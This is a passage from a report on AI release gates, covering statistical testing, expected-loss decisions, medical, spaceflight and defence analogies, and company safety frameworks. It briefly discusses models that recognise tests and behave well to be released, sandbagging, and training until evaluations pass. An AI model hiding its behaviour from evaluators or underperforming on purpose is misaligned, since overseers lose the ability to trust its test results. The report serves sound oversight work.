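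For Larch, the null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at least one in 100. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets that the true rate is one in 1,000. After each trial, the money is multiplied by the probability of the result if the rate is one in 1,000, divided by its probability if the rate is one in 100. A clean trial multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, cutting it by 90%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) sets out Ville's inequality, which guarantees that if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of the money ever reaching c units is at most 1/c. If the gate opens only at 20 units, the false-go rate is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks the results.

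Larch would need 332 clean trials to reach 20 units, compared with 299 in a fixed test that doesn't allow early looks at the results, so being able to look at any time takes 33 extra trials. With one failure, it would need 586 clean trials. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes another practical benefit, that e-values from different times can be multiplied together without losing validity. P-values can't be combined that way when earlier results influence whether testing continues.

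A test that Abraham Wald described in 1945 uses the same ratio and has the same weakness. Testing may go on almost indefinitely when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this as a reason why medical trials rarely use Wald's test. If Larch fails about once in 250 trials, the gains and losses in the betting game nearly cancel, and the money may never reach 20. A gate therefore needs a maximum number of trials and a rule for what to do when they run out. The natural rule is a hold, because the trials haven't yet shown that Larch is safe enough.

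Red teams raise a further problem because they look for weak spots instead of sampling ordinary use. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by running two betting games at once. The first is a bet against the hypothesis that the model performs well enough on every sizeable group of inputs. Winning it means the auditor has found a failure, and this game controls the risk of a false alarm. The second is a bet against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a set budget. Winning it means the model has passed the audit, and this game controls the risk of a false pass.

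The auditor can declare a failure at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the budget is spent. An auditor who is still adapting might find the weak spot on the next attempt, so an early pass would depend on predicting what the auditor will do.

In simulations, an auditor who knew where a model was weak needed only about 15 to 25 observations to establish the failure. Audits with a fixed, unpromising plan often passed models with a weak spot. The researchers point out that such a pass is mathematically correct, because the model did pass that audit, but readers may take it as proof that the model is robust. The experiments also covered only weak spots that make up at least 5% of inputs. A jailbreak that works on one request in a million is far outside that range, and a statistically valid audit can still miss it if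 the auditor never thinks to test for it.

### Whether to go, hold or test again

A developer may reach a gate while the evidence is still mixed, and must then choose whether to proceed, hold the model back or run another test. The developer can compare these options by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that Larch is dangerous. In millions of pounds, releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 of harm, holding back any model, safe or dangerous, costs 10, and a further test costs 2. Only the ratios between these amounts matter. The test catches 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity).

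Proceeding without testing has an expected cost of 2% × 1,000, or 20. Holding costs 10. If the developer tests first, there is an 11.4% chance that the test flags Larch, correctly or falsely, and the resulting hold adds 1.14 to the expected cost. There is also a 0.4% chance that Larch is dangerous and the test misses it, which adds 4. The test itself costs 2, bringing the total to 7.14, so testing first is the best choice.

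The test is worth paying for only because its result changes the decision. Proceeding has a lower expected loss than holding when the chance of danger is below 10/1,000, or 1%. A clean result lowers that chance from 2% to 0.45%, which favors proceeding, while a flag raises it to 14%, which favors holding.

Changing one input at a time shows when each choice wins:

| Change | Go at once | Hold | Test first | Best choice |
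|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10 | 7.14 | Test |
| Chance of danger 0.2% | 2 | 10 | 3.41 | Go |
| Chance of danger 5% | 50 | 10 | 13.35 | Hold |
| Harm 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 43.14 | Hold |
| Cost of holding 200 | 20 | 200 | 28.80 | Go |
| Sensitivity 50% | 20 | 10 | 13.08 | Hold |

All of these inputs are guesses, but large errors in them often don't change the decision. With the other inputs unchanged, testing first is best for any chance of danger between about 0.4% and 3.4%, so two reviewers who estimate that chance at 1% and 3% can agree to test first without settling who is right. If their estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation can't settle the decision, but it does show that they need to narrow down the chance of danger.

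The guess about sensitivity is the riskiest. The forum post *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test's sensitivity is 60% than if it is 99%. In this example, testing first would have an expected loss of 3.38 at 99% sensitivity and 11.10 at 60%, where holding is the better choice.

A test's sensitivity also falls when the model has already passed similar gates. In the earlier example with a shared blind spot, about nine in ten of the dangerous models that pass three gates cannot be detected by any gate of that kind. A fourth such test that catches 80% of the detectable ones would catch only about 8% of all the dangerous models that remain. If the chance of danger is still 2%, testing first has an expected loss of 21.4, which is worse than proceeding without the test and more than twice the loss from holding. In that case, the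 developer should use a different kind of test or hold the model back.

The decision also depends on whose losses count. The developer bears the losses from delay, but much of the harm would fall on other people. If the developer counts only a tenth of the harm, the loss is 2 for going at once, 3.54 for testing first and 10 for holding, so the same facts now favour immediate release.

### Retesting after a repair

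When a model fails, the developer normally repairs it and tests it again. Suppose a flawed checkpoint has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and each repair leaves the flaw in place but changes the model enough to make the next result independent. The chance that at least one of ten such checkpoints passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. To keep that chance at 10%, each test would need a false-pass rate of about 1%.

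The 65% assumes that all ten checkpoints are flawed. A 2025 forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, considers a case in which some are not. A developer has a list of ideas for training a well-behaved model, each with a 10% chance of working. A test passes 90% of well-behaved models and 10% of the others, but a badly behaved model can learn to get around it with only a small change.

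If the developer makes passing the test part of the training objective, the final model will pass, but the chance that it is well behaved probably stays near 10%, because training has only taught the bad models not to show their bad behaviour in the test. If the developer instead saves the test until the end, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being well behaved. This follows from Bayes' rule, since 9% of all candidates are good models that pass and another 9% are bad models that pass.

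One commenter objected that the ideas are unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Alignment may be easy, so that most of them work, or hard, so that almost none do. The number of attempts then matters a great deal. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being well behaved. If the developer was prepared to try ten models and one of them passes, the chance is about 15%, and with unlimited attempts it falls back to 10%. A reviewer who doesn't know how many models failed first can't judge how likely the passing model is to be well behaved.

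### Training until the tests pass

In 2025 the pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist raised a related objection to the report, called a system card, that the AI company Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. As nostalgebraist understood it, the company ran the same evaluations on many checkpoints and used the results to steer training until the model passed enough of them. This process guarantees that the released model passes, so the pass is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

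Two kinds of bad model would pass the tests. One recognises the tests and behaves well so that it will be released. The other has learned to behave well in the situations the tests cover but keeps its bad tendencies everywhere else. A released checkpoint might also just be the first to pass by luck. An outside evaluator advised against deploying an early checkpoint of Opus 4 and did not evaluate the version Anthropic released. In nostalgebraist's view, a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model would publish a document very similar to Anthropic's.

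Several people who wrote the assessment replied that this didn't describe their process accurately. They had mostly searched for bad behaviour with changing methods instead of running a fixed list of tests. They deliberately avoided training on examples similar to some of the behaviours they found, because that would have been too narrow a fix. They also said that the alignment assessment wasn't a safety case, and that the main argument for release was that the model lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. But one of them conceded that the same problem can arise with adaptive testing, since a developer can also keep adjusting a model until its best red team stops finding anything. Another acknowledged that the evaluations used in training had not been completely separate from those used to judge the result.

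Given the replies, the objection is weaker for Opus 4 than it is in general, but it still applies to any developer who trains against a test and then presents a pass on that test as proof of safety.

The most direct remedy is a held-out test, one that plays no part in training. In August 2026, Anthropic described an automated system that searches for ways to correct a model's misbehaviour. For each problem, the system tries to improve the model's score on three to five benchmarks. Those for jailbreaks contain harmful requests disguised in three different ways. A further benchmark, which the system never sees, then shows whether the improvement carries over to new cases.

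If a model fails a held-out test and the developer uses the result to guide a repair, the test has become part of training, as nostalgebraist recognised. So a developer who expects to need three attempts should prepare three held-out tests and use one each time. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, another forum post, adds that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that whatever the developer leaves out of training determines how well anyone can measure alignment afterwards. The developer has to choose which measures to hold back before training starts.

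A new red team that hasn't seen the earlier attacks or the repair stays useful for longer than a list of prompts, because it won't concentrate on the weaknesses the developer already knows about. It may still share blind spots with the old team, particularly if both use the same tools.

The remaining safeguard is a limit on attempts. After, say, three failures, the developer would stop adjusting the model and either go back to a much earlier checkpoint or rethink the training method. If a model passes, its report should give the number of failed attempts, including those on abandoned checkpoints.

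### What to do with a partial result

An early failure should normally stop the work straight away, while somebody checks that it is real. If the failure demonstrates a dangerous ability, no number of later clean trials can cancel it. Ciolino and colleagues recommend treating the stopping rules of medical trials as guidance, so that a review board can weigh other information. A developer who wants the same freedom to continue after a bad interim result has to calculate the pass mark as if the rule for stopping early didn't exist, or false gos will be more common than planned.

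If early results are clean, testing should continue. The gate can open before the planned end only if the evidence crosses a threshold for passing early that the developer set in advance. When an adaptive red team does the testing, no early pass is valid. While testing continues, the developer can keep Larch running under its existing restrictions but shouldn't give it new users or new access.

When two tests conflict, the developer should weigh each result by the test's accuracy rather than just count passes and failures. In the expected-loss example, a flag from a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity multiplies the odds of danger by 8, and a clean result from an equally good, independent test divides them by 4.5. Together, the two results raise the chance of danger from 2% to 3.5%, so the developer should hold. A second independent clean result would lower it to 0.8%, which is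 low enough to proceed. Rerunning the same test would add much less, because it would probably make the same mistakes. Before calculating any of this, the developer should check whether the two tests measured the same thing. If a model fails to hack a network with ordinary tools but succeeds with better ones, the developer should base the decision on the success.

Developers sometimes report that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, which is literally true of every model. Reviewers need to convert this into a rough probability and compare it with the level above which holding is better than proceeding, which was 1% in the example. Above that level, the developer should treat the model as having the ability, and either apply the safeguards the ability requires or hold. The decision should also name the test result that would settle whether the model has the ability, and a date for getting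 it. Otherwise, "cannot rule out" can be used to justify holding indefinitely, or become a routine statement that people make before proceeding anyway.

A failure that the developer has repaired but not retested still counts as a failure. In the example, the chance of danger after a flag is 14%. Even if nine repairs in ten succeed, the chance is 1.4%, above the 1% limit. A clean result on a new test of the same quality would lower it to about 0.3%. The retest should include the original attack, new attacks of the same type and a sample of the tests Larch passed before, since a repair can break something else. If work must continue before the retest, Larch should continue only under restrictions that would be adequate if the repair had failed.

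## Staged programmes in medicine, spaceflight, defence and public research

Medicine, spaceflight and defence have used gates for decades, long enough for later stages to expose many of the earlier decisions that were wrong.

### How many drugs pass each phase

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before a regulator decides whether to approve it. Phase 1 tests the drug in a small group, often healthy volunteers, mainly to find safe doses. Phase 2 tests whether it works against a particular disease, and Phase 3 tests it in larger populations and compares it with other treatments. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, followed industry programmes through these phases from 2000 to 2015, counting each drug-disease pair as one programme.

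| Step | All programmes | Cancer | Vaccines for infectious disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 66.4% | 57.6% | 76.8% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 58.3% | 32.7% | 58.2% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 59.0% | 35.5% | 85.4% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 13.8% | 3.4% | 33.4% |

The first three rates for all programmes multiply to 23%, well above the overall figure of 13.8%. A drug still in Phase 2 trials counts as having passed Phase 1, but the overall figure leaves it out because its outcome is still unknown. The counting method used in earlier studies gives 6.9% for the same data. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an industry analysis of 7,455 programmes between 2006 and 2015, which found rates of 9.6% overall and 30.7% at Phase 2. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, later put the overall rate for 2011 to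 2020 at 7.9%.

These rates show how much uncertainty remains after early gates. About four in ten programmes that reach Phase 3 never win approval, and for cancer drugs it is nearly two in three, even though each sponsor has already decided twice to proceed. The early trials are smaller and shorter, and they often measure outcomes that are easier to observe than survival. The rates don't measure how well the gates detect bad drugs, because Wong and colleagues count a success in Phases 1 and 2 when the company starts the next phase, so a good drug dropped for commercial reasons counts as a failure.

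### Who may stop a trial

During a large trial, an independent committee, usually called a data and safety monitoring board, reviews the accumulating results. In many trials neither the doctors nor the patients know who is receiving the drug, but the board can compare the groups. The protocol *Convergent Hybrid Ablation Versus Catheter Ablation in Patients With Persistent Atrial Fibrillation* requires a board of at least three senior experts with no ties to the sponsor or the trial, who meet every year and whenever a safety concern arises. *Rationale and design of the randomized multicentre His Optimized Pacing Evaluated for Heart Failure* describes a heart pacing trial whose board will recommend stopping early if deaths from any cause rise significantly in the treated group, and can ask for extra interim analyses.

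The board recommends whether to continue and the trial's leaders decide, guided by stopping rules like those in the previous section. This keeps the decision away from people who want the trial to succeed. It also keeps interim results from them, so they can't adjust the trial to improve the numbers. An AI developer lacks both protections if its training team sees every red-team result as it arrives.

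### TGN1412: a correct procedure with the wrong criterion

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating immune cells called T cells. All six had a violent immune reaction called a cytokine storm and needed intensive care. They survived, but *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody engineering, reports that some suffered permanent injury.

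The developer had tested the drug, an antibody, on monkeys and set the first human dose at one five-hundredth of the highest dose that had caused them no harm. That safety margin depended on humans responding roughly as monkeys do. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, attributes the drug's different potency in humans and monkeys to a subtle difference between their versions of its target. *Living in LALA land?* adds that researchers had probably also underestimated the role of another part of the antibody. The monkeys had released low levels of the same immune signals, which was a warning.

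According to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, the TGN1412 trial followed the accepted methods of 2006. Stricter compliance checks would therefore not have helped. An expert inquiry under Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, and European regulators issued a new guideline in 2007. Developers of high-risk drugs now use all the available evidence to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, instead of relying on a fraction of a safe animal dose.

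The other main change was staggered dosing. The six men had received TGN1412 within little more than an hour, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. Researchers now give a new drug to one volunteer and wait before treating the next.

Staggering doses doesn't help if nobody acts on the first bad result. In 2016, a volunteer in Rennes, France, fell ill during a trial of another drug, BIA 10-2474, after groups on lower doses had shown no serious problems. The other members of his group received their next dose the morning after he went to hospital. He died a week later. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes how European regulators then revised their guideline again.

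### CAST: improving the measure and raising the death rate

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs should prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this by giving patients encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. Patients entered the comparison only after one of the drugs had suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment had already succeeded by the usual measure.

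In 1989, the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide after an interim analysis showed more deaths on the two drugs than on placebo. Echt and colleagues published the full results in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine alone, and *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that this part also ended early, in 1992, because of higher mortality.

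An earlier, much smaller trial had produced similar results. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines that trial, which tested a similar drug, lorcainide, in 95 patients. After six weeks, 8% of the lorcainide patients available for measurement had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% on placebo. But nine of the 48 lorcainide patients had died, compared with one of 47 on placebo. The arrhythmia measurement covered only patients who were still alive and available, so it left out some of the worst outcomes. The researchers concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmias and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. The trial took place in 1980, but its results were not published until 1993, too late to warn CAST's designers.

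CAST's original statistical plan used a one-sided test for benefit. Before seeing any results, the monitoring board made the test stricter and added a boundary for harm, as Friedman and colleagues described in 1993. Without that change, the trial would have had no formal rule for a harmful result, which is what occurred.

The usual lesson is that a plausible mechanism is no substitute for a trial that measures deaths. The philosopher Bennett Holman disputes this. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses his view that the history shows massive bias from drug companies' financial interests, and so can't settle whether statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. Both readings matter for AI gates, because a refusal rate is a proxy for the harm a model will do, and the developer who chooses the proxy usually benefits when the model passes.

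### Challenger: who had to prove what

NASA divides a space project into phases, from concept studies through design and construction to operation and closure. A review called a key decision point comes before each phase. An independent board assesses the project, and a senior official can approve it, approve it with required actions, ask for more information, keep it in its current phase or begin to terminate it. These outcomes closely resemble the go, conditional go, hold and no-go decisions at an AI gate.

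A launch has its own final gate, the flight readiness review. The space shuttle Challenger passed its review in January 1986, but forecasters then predicted an unusually cold night. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, allowing hot gas to escape.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended in a telephone conference that NASA wait until the booster joints were at least 12°C (53°F), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. They expected the joints to be at about −2°C. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager, and the company then reversed its advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off,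 killing all seven people on board.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, found that the officials who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' objection and had known little about the recent history of the joint. After earlier damage to the seals, a NASA manager had imposed a formal restriction on launches in 1985 and then waived it for each later flight. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly told the Commission that the engineers had to prove that night that it was unsafe to fly, although a contractor normally had to prove that it was safe.

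In statistical terms, the managers had changed the null hypothesis from "dangerous" to "safe". The engineers' charts showed only flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with joints at 17°C (63°F) or below had heat damage, compared with three of 20 at 19°C (66°F) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line afterwards. Even the full data would have been too weak to prove that a launch at −2°C would fail, but they also gave no support for the claim that it was safe, because no shuttle had flown anywhere near that temperature.

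In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers and managers had, over several years, examined each case of seal damage, seen the shuttle return safely and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. She called this the normalisation of deviance, and rejected the view that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. When NASA managers asked for numbers on the evening before the launch, they were applying their usual standard of evidence, which the engineers couldn't meet at short notice.

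Charles Perrow, who also studied accidents, objected in 1999 that this explanation substitutes culture for power. Thiokol depended on NASA for business, and the people with authority wanted to launch. The Commission had likewise concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to satisfy a major customer.

If Vaughan is right, a developer needs written limits that nobody can relax merely because earlier violations ended well. If Perrow is right, the person who judges the evidence must not depend on anyone who wants to proceed. The account of that evening fits both explanations, and a gate can include both remedies.

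### The F-35: buying before testing was complete

The US Department of Defense has three main acquisition milestones. Milestone A begins work to mature the technology, Milestone B begins full development, and Milestone C allows production. Production starts at a low rate, so that the armed forces have aircraft or vehicles for operational testing, in which ordinary crews use them under realistic conditions. By law, a major programme can't go beyond low-rate production until that testing is complete. If the low-rate quantity is more than a tenth of the planned total, the department must tell Congress why.

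Cybersecurity tests follow an order similar to the usual one for AI models. A presentation by DARPA (2025), the US defence research agency, lists six steps in cybersecurity testing. Testers establish the requirements, map the routes of attack, look for weaknesses together with the developers, and attack the system as an adversary would. They repeat the cooperative and adversarial steps at the operational stage. However, DARPA said that no part of the defence department had proper guidelines for certifying and using red teams for AI.

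The F-35 fighter went into production before its first flight in 2006. The Pentagon believed that computer models had become good enough to find most design faults, and that overlapping testing and production would deliver aircraft sooner. In 2012 its acting head of acquisition called the decision "acquisition malpractice".

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, repeatedly warned about the overlap. In a 2022 report quoted by Defense One (2022), it said the programme was years behind in development while buying up to 152 aircraft a year. Each aircraft built before operational testing ended could need expensive changes if the tests found a fault. Reason quotes the auditors' estimate that the department would have bought a third of all its F-35s before deciding the aircraft was ready for full-rate production. The auditors counted 826 unresolved deficiencies.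 Delays to a flight simulator needed for the tests were a major reason that decision was repeatedly postponed.

Even so, production continued. A low-rate limit is meant to keep the number of untested aircraft small, but here it allowed buying to continue for as long as testing was late. The programme eventually completed its initial operational testing, and its original development phase ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO. By then, acquisition costs were $46.6 billion above the 2012 estimate, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. The auditors don't attribute the whole increase to the overlap.

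According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* report, delays in testing TR-3, an upgrade to the aircraft's computers, led the department to hold deliveries for a year while the factory kept building jets. The upgrade still wasn't finished when the hold ended in July 2024, and the Pentagon accepted jets with a reduced version of the software. Defense One (2025) reports that officials expected deliveries of combat-capable aircraft to begin in 2026, three years late. The decision was a conditional go under a weaker criterion than the original. Accepting limited aircraft for training may have been sensible, but the parked jets also made it costly to keep waiting.

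By fiscal year 2025, F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only 44% of the time, down from 67% in 2021, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026). Those figures concern maintenance and readiness, so they don't show what early production cost.

### Research funding in phases

Public research agencies use gates to decide which projects get more money. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that originally aimed to use advanced AI in critical systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Its three technical areas covered tools, machine learning and practical applications.

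ARIA funded several machine learning teams to write full proposals, after which one organisation would receive £18 million. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's June 2025 call for this second phase, required the winner to be a British non-profit with strong cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to keep decisions about the technology in the service of humanity. The winner also had to show conditional commitments of at least £3.6 million from other funders. Applicants had to forecast their technical progress, including any that would come from general improvements in AI.

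ARIA stopped the selection before making any award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably appear anyway. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. When a colleague suggested stopping immediately, he agreed, and the chief executive approved. Ammann confirms in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the £18 million moved to the tools.

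ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a tender notice for work on applications, estimated that two to four successful teams would advance from defining customers' needs to a second phase with significant funding. ARIA later cancelled the second-phase call and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress in AI had disproved its assumption that high-risk models might not become openly available. ARIA let existing projects finish and considered extensions for a few outstanding teams.

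The written conditions in both cases described picking the best candidates, but neither gate did this. ARIA instead decided that the next stage was no longer worth entering. Test scores alone can't settle that question, so somebody at the gate has to check whether the assumptions behind the plan still hold. The freedom to depart from written conditions would be dangerous, however, if a developer used it to drop a safety condition that a model was about to fail.

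The programme also has a conventional gate. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call from February, set a go/no-go decision after 12 months for the teams building tools. Teams working on the underlying software had to show that they could gather and define its requirements, and teams working on interfaces had to design and test a small set of interfaces. ARIA would close a project if it had no viable way forward. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page doesn't give individual teams' results.

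ARIA's newer cybersecurity projects have much more frequent reviews. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attack by an independent red team and one week of review. ARIA must approve the next target before another cycle starts. The cycle includes a red team because a proof covers only the written specification, which may leave out a real route of attack.

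DARPA built the same separation into an earlier programme on protecting machine-learning systems from deceptive inputs. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) planned three phases over 48 months, with harder kinds of data in the later ones, and barred any organisation from both developing defences and running the evaluations. The programme used only published attacks and ruled out inventing new ones for the research. This made comparisons fairer but provided less evidence about attackers who adapt. DARPA's *GARD* page lists the testing tools the programme released but no decisions between phases.

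### What carries over to AI

Evidence accumulates across drug trials because the drug stays the same, so a dose found safe in Phase 1 is still relevant in Phase 3. An AI system such as Larch can change between any two gates. The F-35 is a closer comparison, since its new computers and software needed their own tests after the aircraft had been flying for years. An AI approval should therefore name the exact version and its permitted tools and access, and list the changes that would require a new decision.

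CAST could detect a harm its designers hadn't expected because it counted every death and had a placebo group. In a limited release, a developer can detect common problems in a similar way by randomly giving some users the new model and others the old one, then comparing complaints and incidents of every kind. This won't work for a rare catastrophe, and no single outcome covers everything an AI model might do wrong. The model may also harm people who never agreed to take part.

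Staggered exposure transfers only partly to AI development. It works when harm appears before the next step and stays within the group already exposed. Giving Larch to a hundred firms before a million users meets those conditions for many kinds of misuse. It doesn't protect against a copy escaping during training or a thief taking the weights, because the damage could then spread beyond the first group.

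AI testers have a large advantage in the number of tests they can run. NASA had 24 earlier flights and CAST had about 1,500 patients in its main comparison, but Larch's developer can run the same frozen model many thousands of times and restore it after every test. However, these runs vary less than a trial with the same number of patients would, because patients differ from one another and every copy of Larch has the same flaws in its weights. Any weakness that the tests miss will therefore be present in every copy after release.

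The greatest difference is that a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell its product, while AI developers still make most gate decisions about their own models. Developers could copy the monitoring board without waiting for a law. They could appoint a few outside experts who see the results before the product team does, and agree with them in advance on what would lead the board to recommend a halt. The board's recommendation would also need some force, for example through a rule that only the company's directors can overrule it, in writing. Otherwise the board could end up in the same position as GAO, which was independent and had good information about the F-35 but had no power to stop production.

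## Gating rules that AI companies and laws have written down

AI developers wrote most of the rules for their own gates and can change them. The documents are good evidence of what a company promised on a given date, but weak evidence of what it did. Since 2019, companies have moved the promised tests earlier, from release into training, but have made the promised consequences of failing them more conditional.

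### From staged release to a promise to pause

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It first published a version about a twelfth of that size, then larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how easily it could be misused. In November it published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had never stated what evidence would stop it from moving to the next size, and it couldn't recall weights it had already published.

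Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models, including GPT-4, before release. They agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review, but both companies stood to profit from the releases the board was judging. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had run small tests of an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board reviewed it.

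Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It also promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

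A rule based on multiples of compute spaces tests unevenly over time. If Larch trains at a steady rate for 100 days and is tested each time its total compute quadruples, with the last test on day 100, the tests fall on about days 2, 6, 25 and 100, so three quarters of the run is between the last two. The three-month rule would add a test near day 90. Anthropic also set its warning level low enough that a model at that level would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. Since six is more than four, a model that just missed the warning level at one test should be tested again before it becomes dangerous. That reasoning holds only if ability grows fairly smoothly with compute.

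Other companies chose different intervals. In December 2023 OpenAI adopted a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The framework limited both deployment and further development based on a model's risk level, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase. The three companies were training similar kinds of model, so they presumably chose twofold, fourfold and sixfold intervals based on what was practical. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its calendar interval between tests from three months to six.

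### OpenAI's two thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be added to the list, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

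Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

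If Larch reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would require strong protection for its weights during further development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use by staff. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the protection for the weights, even though a model with that rating would help as much as a capable mid-career engineer assigned to assist each researcher.

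The Critical threshold is the one that gates training. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development and must also halt further work on the model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not specified them. This leaves the hardest part of the rule to be decided when the company has a valuable half-trained model and strong reasons to find its own safeguards sufficient.

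Several groups at OpenAI take part in the decision. Staff prepare a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well they work. According to OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders, who can reject the advice. A safety committee of the board oversees the leaders, and OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release.

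OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, is the most informative text on handling inconclusive results. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Some of its automated tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. The company therefore adds expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, then makes a "holistic judgment". It also says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Erring on the side of caution is right, as the expected-loss example showed, but OpenAI is describing what it has done in some cases and doesn't commit to always doing it.

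The Preparedness Framework has a separate rule for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Testers must either find a method that overcomes it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. Nobody has a standard way to calculate this estimate, so how cautious it is depends on who makes it.

OpenAI's two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The legal one includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the "thousands" of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. But the legal document applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. Its tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and it has none yet for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including the parts that go beyond the law.

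### The review between OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it controls a model from training to release. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, according to a summary in the Japanese press, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

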